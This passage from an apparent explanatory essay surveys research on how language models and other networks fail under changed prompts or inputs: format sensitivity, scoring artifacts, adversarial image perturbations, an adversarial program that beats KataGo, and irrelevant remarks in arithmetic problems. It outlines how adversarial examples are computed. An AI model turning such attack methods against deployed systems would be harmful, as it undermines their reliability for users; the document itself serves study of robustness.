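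Inspection can also detect a new ability early. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the rotation method to measure how far the network had developed it, and this measure improved steadily before test accuracy suddenly rose. But they could construct the measure only after analyzing a network that had finished training.

In one well-known case, researchers did find a new weakness by inspecting a model. In 2021 Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that a written word might override the picture. When they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Inspecting the neurons had helped them work out what kind of mistake to look for, but they had to run the model to find out whether it made that mistake.

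## Tests that change only the format of a prompt

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.11 with 9.8 correctly in one layout and incorrectly in another, although the question was the same. Researchers test how common such format sensitivity is by giving a model the same questions in several equivalent layouts and comparing the scores.

The table shows one question in three formats. A slash marks a new line.

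| Format | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Letters for the options | Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? A) Venus B) Mercury Answer: |
| Capitals, dashes and numbers | QUESTION- Which planet is closest to the Sun? / 1. Venus / 2. Mercury / ANSWER- |
| Small letters and Roman numerals | question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? / (i) Venus / (ii) Mercury / answer: |

The spread is the gap between a model's best and worst scores across the formats tested. If a model answers 71% of a test correctly in one format, 66% in another and 58% in a third, its spread is 13 percentage points. Adding formats can raise the spread but never lower it, so spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are not directly comparable.

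### The 76-point spread of 2023

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt's format as a set of separate choices that leave the words unchanged: the separator after a label such as "Passage" or "Answer", the spacing between parts, the capitalization, and the numbering style of any answer options.

A few values for each choice combine into a very large number of formats, and testing every one on a thousand questions would take a lot of computation. So the researchers' program, FormatSpread, tests formats on small batches of questions. After each batch, it updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, then picks the next format at random, favouring those most likely to be the best. It uses half its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

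They applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread was 76 points, on one task with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. Later papers often quote the 76 points, but six to eight points was more typical even then. Using larger models, adding more solved examples to the prompt and training on instructions did not eliminate the effect.

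Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering the solved examples in a prompt can also change accuracy a great deal, and that the best order for one model is often not the best for another. Bertsch and colleagues later found a much smaller effect when the prompt contained hundreds of examples. The order of multiple-choice options also affects which one a model picks, partly because models are biased towards particular option labels.

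### Format effects in newer models

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator between solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU's exam questions, the choice of separator changed the score of Llama-3.1-8B by up to 18.3 points, Qwen2.5-7B by up to 23.5 and Gemma-2-9B by up to 29.4. Greater size did not reduce the effect, as scores on a test of common sense varied by 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

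GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". Its average across all the characters tested was 69.3%, so "?" was unusually bad. "?" may also not be a neutral separator, since it normally ends a question.

Leading models' scores varied less when only the older kinds of format changed. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on selected tasks with formats like those of Sclar and colleagues. On some tasks, scores with the best and worst formats still differed by 8 to 10 points.

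Changes to a prompt's format are easy to confuse with damage to its text. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested both on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Word-level changes include typos and words run together. The table shows the average drop in score across the benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most harmful version of each kind of change.

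| Model | Padding | Word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Padding is the only pure format change in the table. It hardly affected the two commercial models but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points. Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models lose about as much as open ones, but this fits the results for typos better than those for format.

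GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests and might do better with more, but reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked step by step, three kinds of word-level change still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without step-by-step work. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored how well robots had carried out instructions. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent across paraphrases but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

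Rewording a puzzle can affect a model's accuracy more than reordering its statements. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles about which object stands in front of which. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewording them, for example from "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A", lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points.

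Format tests tend to cover older models, but *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) included some more recent ones, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eliav generated facts about 8,780 fictional guilds, creatures and solar systems and wrote them in four layouts: plain text, prose, tables, and markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings and bold type. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model recalled nearly all the facts in every layout.

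With longer texts, the results diverged. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest with plain text, at 87%, and only 67% with markdown or prose. Three quarters of its wrong answers with markdown were refusals that cited a lack of information. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed between 93% and 100%.

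Each of these figures comes from 20 questions asked three times, so differences of a few points mean little. The tables also take about 37% more tokens than the plain text. That difference in length could help explain why Sonnet 5 did well with plain text, but not why Haiku did badly with it.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in various situations. Their choices did not shift reliably when another model reworded 262 of the prompts. This is only weak evidence about rewording by people because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, a model's paraphrases may standardize the language and make it easier to process. Small changes of layout seem to affect recent commercial models less than they affected the models of 2023, at least in short prompts.

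### Phrasings that suit some questions and not others

A model's average score can stay the same when a prompt's format changes, even if its answers to individual questions change. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of this sensitivity an average does not show. The table shows the calculation with invented scores, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Gap between best and worst |
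|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Phrasing A has the highest average and C the lowest, so the spread for the whole test is 0.4. On a single question, however, the gap between the best and worst phrasing averages 0.8. Sadrieh calls the difference the interaction between phrasing and example, and expresses it as a fraction:

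interaction fraction = 1 − 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%

The fraction would be zero if one phrasing were best on every question and another worst on every question. In the table, phrasing A is the best on average, but the model gets question 4 wrong with A and right with either of the other phrasings.

Sadrieh trained four open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in several ways, then tested them on 11 sets of questions from types of task not in the training data. The interaction accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, so comparing whole-test scores would miss more than half of it. The share was above 70% for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but only 15% for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few phrasings did badly throughout. The share fell from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one.

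The 54% comes from comparing two ranges, so it is not a share of variance in the usual sense. Ranges depend on extremes, so a single unlucky phrasing is enough to give a question a gap of 1.

### Rigid scoring and real changes of answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Many scoring programs look for an exact string or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without checking what the written answer means. If option B is Mercury and the model writes "the planet Mercury", a program that expects "B" marks the answer wrong.

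Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's scores under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

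In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models to answer in five output formats and found that most of the variation in accuracy came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Accuracy differed between the best and worst formats by an average of 76 points for Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, and by 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. One format required JSON, a standard notation for data, with no markdown. Phi-4 still began 85% of its answers in that format with a markdown code marker, and the program could read only 2.8% of them. Mehta also cut off every answer at 24 tokens, which may have made some unreadable. A person would hardly notice the stray marker, but it is a real failure if another program has to use the answer.

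The scoring method that is too rigid seems to vary from test to test. Seleznyov and colleagues also tested a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. When its written answer had to match exactly, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points. When they compared option probabilities instead, the standard deviation was only about 1.5 points. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, had found probability scoring very unstable. Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts contained two solved examples in the same format as the question, which may have made the probabilities more reliable.

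Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring, as Hua and colleagues' data show. They had people grade answers to 50 questions from each test. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On the other 48% of GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. It always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot be the reason. The model may have been guessing at hard questions, where a small change in the prompt can easily change the answer. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of robustness, but the results fit Sadrieh's analysis equally well, because the average stays steady while many individual answers change with the template.

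Two later studies also graded answers by meaning, but they changed more than the format. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) put each question in four forms: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. Three AI judges graded answers to the last two forms by majority vote. GLM4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, solved only 12% of the questions in all four forms. Rigid answer matching cannot explain most of this low score, but an open question is usually harder than a choice between true and false.

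Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had an AI judge grade replies to 12,000 instructions, each written in 11 versions. Instructions with higher average scores showed less variation between versions. Scores were capped at 100, which would produce some of this pattern by itself because high averages leave less room for variation. The versions also differed in more than format, since they included typos, vague wording and irrelevant background.

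AI judges can also be sensitive to format. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two answers, and its choice was the same under two equivalent judging prompts on 8 of 10 questions. For GPT-4.1-mini it was the same on 7 of 10. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that anyone who replaces a rigid scorer with a judge should measure the judge's own sensitivity. Hua and colleagues used their judge for an easier task, comparing an answer with a known correct one, and a second judge produced nearly identical scores on ARC-Challenge.

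### Variation on identical prompts

Answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. Mehta ran every prompt five times, and in 42.3% of cases the five answers were not all the same. The usual cause is sampling, the random choice of tokens.

Sampling alone can produce a large spread in scores across formats. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, whatever the format. Over one test in each of ten formats, its best and worst scores will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Real models answer most questions more consistently, so the gap from sampling would normally be smaller.

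Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling but may not make the answers fully repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A chip that serves many users may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it handles at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

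To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to run each format several times and check whether scores differ more between formats than between repeats of the same format. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. They estimate that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variation in whether most open models answer correctly, and for more than a quarter in commercial models. They acknowledge that these figures are upper limits wherever the answers involved sampling, because some of that variation could be due to chance. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, which involves no sampling, so this kind of chance cannot explain the 76-point difference they found between formats.

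### Proposed causes

One proposed cause of this sensitivity to format is that layout often correlates with content in the training text. Lettered options are common in exams, for example, while forums and computer code use other layouts. A model that has learned these correlations may use a change of layout to predict what kind of text comes next. The idea is plausible but hard to test directly, because that would require retraining a model on text without the correlations.

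A second proposal is that models group prompts by wording more than by meaning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined the activations of models with up to four billion parameters. They start from an approximate inequality:

|change in log probability of the answer| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖difference in activations‖

The gradient measures how much the log probability changes when the activations change slightly. If two equivalent prompts led to nearly identical activations, the right-hand side would be close to zero and the model would have to give both prompts nearly the same log probability. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the difference between the activations grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier examined for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together.

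The comparison is not quite fair, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's activations to a standard length, and a distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. A high upper limit also allows a large change in the answer but does not cause one. The researchers tested causation by forcing the activations for two prompts to be the same at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. But some reduction was almost certain, because the later layers then received more similar input.

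Other work also finds that models process equivalent prompts differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that changing "Answer" to "ANSWER" altered how parts of the prompt combined to affect the output, though the model still gave the same correct answer. Su and colleagues found that models attended more to the tokens needed for the task when the prompt used good separators.

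The third proposal concerns training. Sadrieh compared the gradients that different phrasings of the same examples produced in a model with about a billion parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least one phrasing pushed the value up and another pushed it down. If five phrasings pushed each parameter up or down at random, about 94% of parameters would have such a conflict, so the phrasings agreed much more than chance would predict. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, reduced their size by about a fifth.

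### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies change the prompt or how the answer is read, and others retrain the model. The figures in the table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Study | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the separator in the prompt | Su and colleagues | 14.2 points on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B | Addresses only this one choice |
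| Batch calibration | Seleznyov and colleagues | Smaller spread in 6 of 8 models, higher accuracy in all 8 | Classification only; works badly if one answer is much more common |
| Average over several formats | Seleznyov and colleagues | Smaller spread in 4 of 8 models | Lower accuracy; one run per format |
| Light retraining on varied formats | Seleznyov and colleagues | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread in only 1 of 8 models | Needs examples with known answers |
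| Merge gradients by sign | Sadrieh | Nearly half the variation per question in two small models | More memory; no advantage in two larger models |
| Train on four forms of each question | Liu and colleagues | Share solved in all four forms up from 12% to 20% | Four times the training examples |
| Rewrite the prompt automatically | Xie and colleagues | 40.7% less variation in coding tasks | An extra step that may alter the request |

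Batch calibration needs the least computation of the general methods. It averages the model's probabilities over a batch of questions to estimate the format's bias towards each answer, then subtracts that bias. If a model answers "yes" too often in one format, calibration makes "yes" less likely. The method assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, calibration's performance fell more than any other method's, because it treated the real imbalance in the answers as a bias.

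Averaging probabilities across formats fails when one bad format skews the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues instead counted the answer from each format as one vote, which reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases. Voting doesn't require access to the probabilities, but the user still pays for every run.

Sadrieh's merging method deals directly with the conflict between gradients. Suppose three phrasings push a parameter by +3, +2 and −1. The ordinary average is about 1.3. The merging method discards some of the gradient values, then averages only those that point in the stronger direction, which gives 2.5 if all three values were kept. In one of the two small models, the steadier answers came with lower accuracy. Mixing all the phrasings at random gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not make their answers steadier. A developer may therefore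 have to choose between accuracy and steadiness.

Liu and colleagues found that rewriting only about 30% of the questions in all four forms often gave most of the benefit, with fewer than half as many training examples. Training on multiple choice alone brought little improvement, so the variety of forms mattered more than the amount of training.

Developers who mainly need machine-readable output can also use a service that restricts the model to tokens that keep the output valid. This prevents failures like Phi-4's stray markers, but the answer can still be wrong.

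### Comparing models by a single score

A prompt's format can change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place on MMLU by choosing the right separator. In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change.

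A lead of one or two points in a single format is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. A lead of 20 points usually means more, but even that could disappear if the scoring program cannot read one model's answers. Testers can guard against this by using several formats, repeating each one, and reporting the range of scores and the share of unreadable answers. They should also describe the rest of the setup, which has greatly affected scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

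Even a range of scores can hide changes that cancel out. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that adding irrelevant statements to puzzles changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its score hardly moved. Someone who relies on particular answers has to compare them question by question.

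## Tests that change the problem itself

Format tests don't change a question's meaning. Researchers also test networks by changing the content, such as by altering a picture's pixels or adding a remark to a word problem. A person would usually not notice the change, or would know how to handle it, but it can make a network fail on a problem it had just solved.

### Pictures with imperceptible changes

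Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Let x be the list of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and f(x) the network's label. They looked for the change r that solves

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where l is the wrong label and ‖r‖ is the size of the change. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels and leaves the parameters as they are. It succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, classified a whole series of slightly altered pictures as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

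Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen to fool a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, yet 51% still got the right label. A smaller network mislabeled 20.3% of the digits altered to fool another network, although stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some altered digits even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so accidents of a single training run cannot fully explain the errors.

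*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, and simple arithmetic explains why. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If we shift every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value has a weight of 0.01, shifting every value by one brightness level, about 0.004, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by less than 0.02.

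### Networks trained on seemingly mislabelled pictures

This arithmetic shows how tiny changes can add up, but not what the network responds to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that it responds to real but fragile patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each picture. For example, a feature might have an average correlation of 0.3 with the label, which an imperceptible change to each picture could lower by 0.5. The feature helps the network classify ordinary pictures, but under attack its correlation falls to −0.2 and it misleads the network. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the network from using such a feature.

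They tested the idea in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs in CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they picked a new class at random, and altered the picture imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the picture the new class as its label. To a person, the result might be an obvious dog with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
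5. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

In another version, a fixed rule determined the new class, so every dog might be labeled "cat". The table also gives results for a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
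| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on unaltered pictures with random labels, and those networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. The alterations must therefore have carried the information that raised the score to 63.3%. If they had merely exploited quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about real cats from them. The fixed-rule version is stronger evidence, although its scores are lower, because a network that learned from the visible dog would label real dogs as cats. The network's correct answers must therefore have come from the faint patterns. This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since separate networks that train on similar data will find similar patterns.

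One objection is that some visible information may have leaked into the labels. Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels, but it cannot explain the fixed-rule result. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples of a different kind, from which a new network cannot learn to classify real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile patterns are not the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the other kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

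Other critics dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learned from pictures without labels, which suggests that they are tied to one way of training. Ilyas and colleagues had described the patterns as incomprehensible to people, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the changes computed for several networks produced a visible frog shape. These objections weaken the claim that networks rely on patterns people can't recognize, but they don't overturn the main result, that a network can be accurate because of patterns that a tiny change destroys.

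### Shortcut learning in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning means learning patterns that are reliable only in data from the same source as the training data, though they are easy to see once somebody points them out. The rulers in the photographs of skin lesions were one example, and a 2018 study of chest X-rays by Zech and colleagues measured another in detail.

Researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other. The networks could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers scored the networks by the probability that an X-ray with pneumonia would rank above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone scored 0.861. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new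 X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

The lower score suggests that the network had partly learned to recognize the hospital. The third hospital's patients and equipment may also have differed in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. A test on pictures from the first two hospitals could not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut worked there.

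### Superhuman Go programs that lose to unusual play

The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, which largely avoided the risk of learning shortcuts from carelessly collected data. It became much stronger than any human professional. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading the game into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned to use the same method against KataGo and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

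Tseng and colleagues tested several defences in 2024, including extra training on the troublesome positions and a different network architecture. Some protected against known attacks, but none withstood opponents newly trained to beat the defended program. KataGo's own games had rarely produced such positions, so training did little to improve its play in them. Its strong play against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

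### Five small kiwis

The best-known test of this kind for language models, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Some versions also included a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

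| Model | Accuracy without the remark | Accuracy with the remark | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The study's often quoted drop of 65% matches Phi-3-mini's fall from its score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. In many school problems, a phrase such as "but five of them were" does mean that the solver should subtract. A learned habit of subtracting after such phrases would resemble the partial rules that researchers found when they inspected models' arithmetic, but it would apply to sentences.

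Changing only the names and numbers had much smaller effects. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the 100 original problems and 94.9% on the new versions, while Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Ivanova and colleagues argued that with only 100 original problems, differences of this size are not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows from their critics' assumptions. The drops caused by irrelevant remarks are too large for this objection to apply.

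A better objection is that the remarks may not be irrelevant. People seldom mention that some fruit is undersized unless it matters, so a solver might reasonably leave that fruit out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest from March 2026, examined this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original remarks had never been published, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new remarks truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models' accuracy fell by zero to two points, which could be due to chance.

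This is good evidence that leading models can ignore a remark that plainly does not matter. It is weaker evidence that the original failures were all reasonable readings, because a language model decided which remarks were ambiguous and may have removed the ones that mislead language models. One rejected remark was that the same bags had held 8 kilograms "last season", which few people would find confusing. A second model used as a judge kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, although the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. Some of the original errors are also hard to defend as reasonable readings. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies worth $291 and must work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

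### Where irrelevant remarks still cause errors

Qu and Gomes also rebuilt the test in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), but a person chose each remark from three candidates. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, fell from 95.0% to 78.0%. Neutral remarks containing the same numbers lowered it only to 89.8%, and neutral remarks without numbers hardly affected it. The extra length therefore explains almost none of the drop, and the extra numbers explain less than a third of it.

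To find where in the network the solution went wrong, they took pairs of prompts in which the model solved the problem with a neutral remark but failed with a misleading one, and copied activations from the neutral prompt into the misleading one. Up to layer 22 of 80, this restored the right answer's probability almost completely, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments suggested that the model chooses its arithmetic operations between these layers and fills in the numbers at about layer 40. The misleading remark therefore seems to affect the choice of operations, such as whether to subtract, more than it affects the reading of the story or the arithmetic.

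Doubling the output of 134 attention heads in those layers that had made the model less likely to use the remark corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of heads elsewhere. This is convincing evidence of where the failures arise, but it doesn't settle the dispute about reasoning. A model would plan a subtraction whether it misapplied a familiar phrase or interpreted the remark as a real instruction.

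The weakness now depends heavily on the model, and also on the language. On the same 100 underlying problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that irrelevant context made GPT-4o-mini collapse, but not the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *DAGGER* (2026) tested problems in Bangla and found that irrelevant context cut the accuracy of the small Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that training on problems with strong distractions improved performance even on unfamiliar kinds of problem, so the weakness comes at least partly from training.

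The Yale Review cites the kiwi problem as an example of jagged intelligence in today's systems. The example fits the models of 2024 well, and many small models since, but it is out of date for the strongest models of 2026, at least when the remark is clearly irrelevant and the problem is in English.

### Facts learned in one direction

Reversing a question is another change that should be harmless. Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also learns who her son is. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that language models often fail to make this inference, and called the failure the reversal curse.

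To control what the model had seen, "The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, each worded 30 ways, such as that a fictional person had composed a fictional piece of music. When the training text gave the description before the name, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training text gave the name first, it succeeded about 0% of the time, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Asked about real celebrities, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child in only 33%.

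Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation. Training on a sentence that runs from A to B teaches the model to produce B after A, but does not make A more probable after B. The invented facts are better evidence than the celebrity result, which could arise simply because people write far more about celebrities than about their parents.

The failure affects facts stored in a model's parameters, but models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which reversed facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt but not after ordinary training on them. Adding restatements and inferences to the training text largely removed the gap. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by adding such text, and a model can avoid it by looking the fact up. Neither remedy changes the underlying asymmetry, so it probably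 persists in 2026 for obscure facts that the training text states in only one order. It is unclear how often it affects the leading models.

### Answers that are improbable as text

Changing a problem can also affect a system's accuracy by making the correct answer more or less probable as text. McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tests used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences, but only 13% when they were improbable sequences of words.

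They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the coded letters fit the correct word 20 times as well as a similar but wrong word, but the wrong word is 50 times as common in that context. The wrong word is then 2.5 times as probable as the correct one. If the model decoded the letters perfectly, they would rule out the wrong word however common it was, so a more common word can replace the correct one only where the model's decoding is unreliable.

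The same researchers repeated the test in 2024 with o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't indicate how large the effect is today.

A related error is to answer the famous version of a question instead of the one asked. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easy problems, some of which were well-known puzzles altered to make them trivial. Models that solved the originals often failed on the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they were recalling the original solution. The best models of late 2026 were still inconsistent in *Humanity's First Exam*, which could be due to a weaker form of the same error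 but does not prove it.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

The tests so far keep a problem about as hard as it was. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made problems harder in controlled steps. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The study tested "reasoning" models of early 2025, such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most comparisons also included versions that answered without long thinking. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times.

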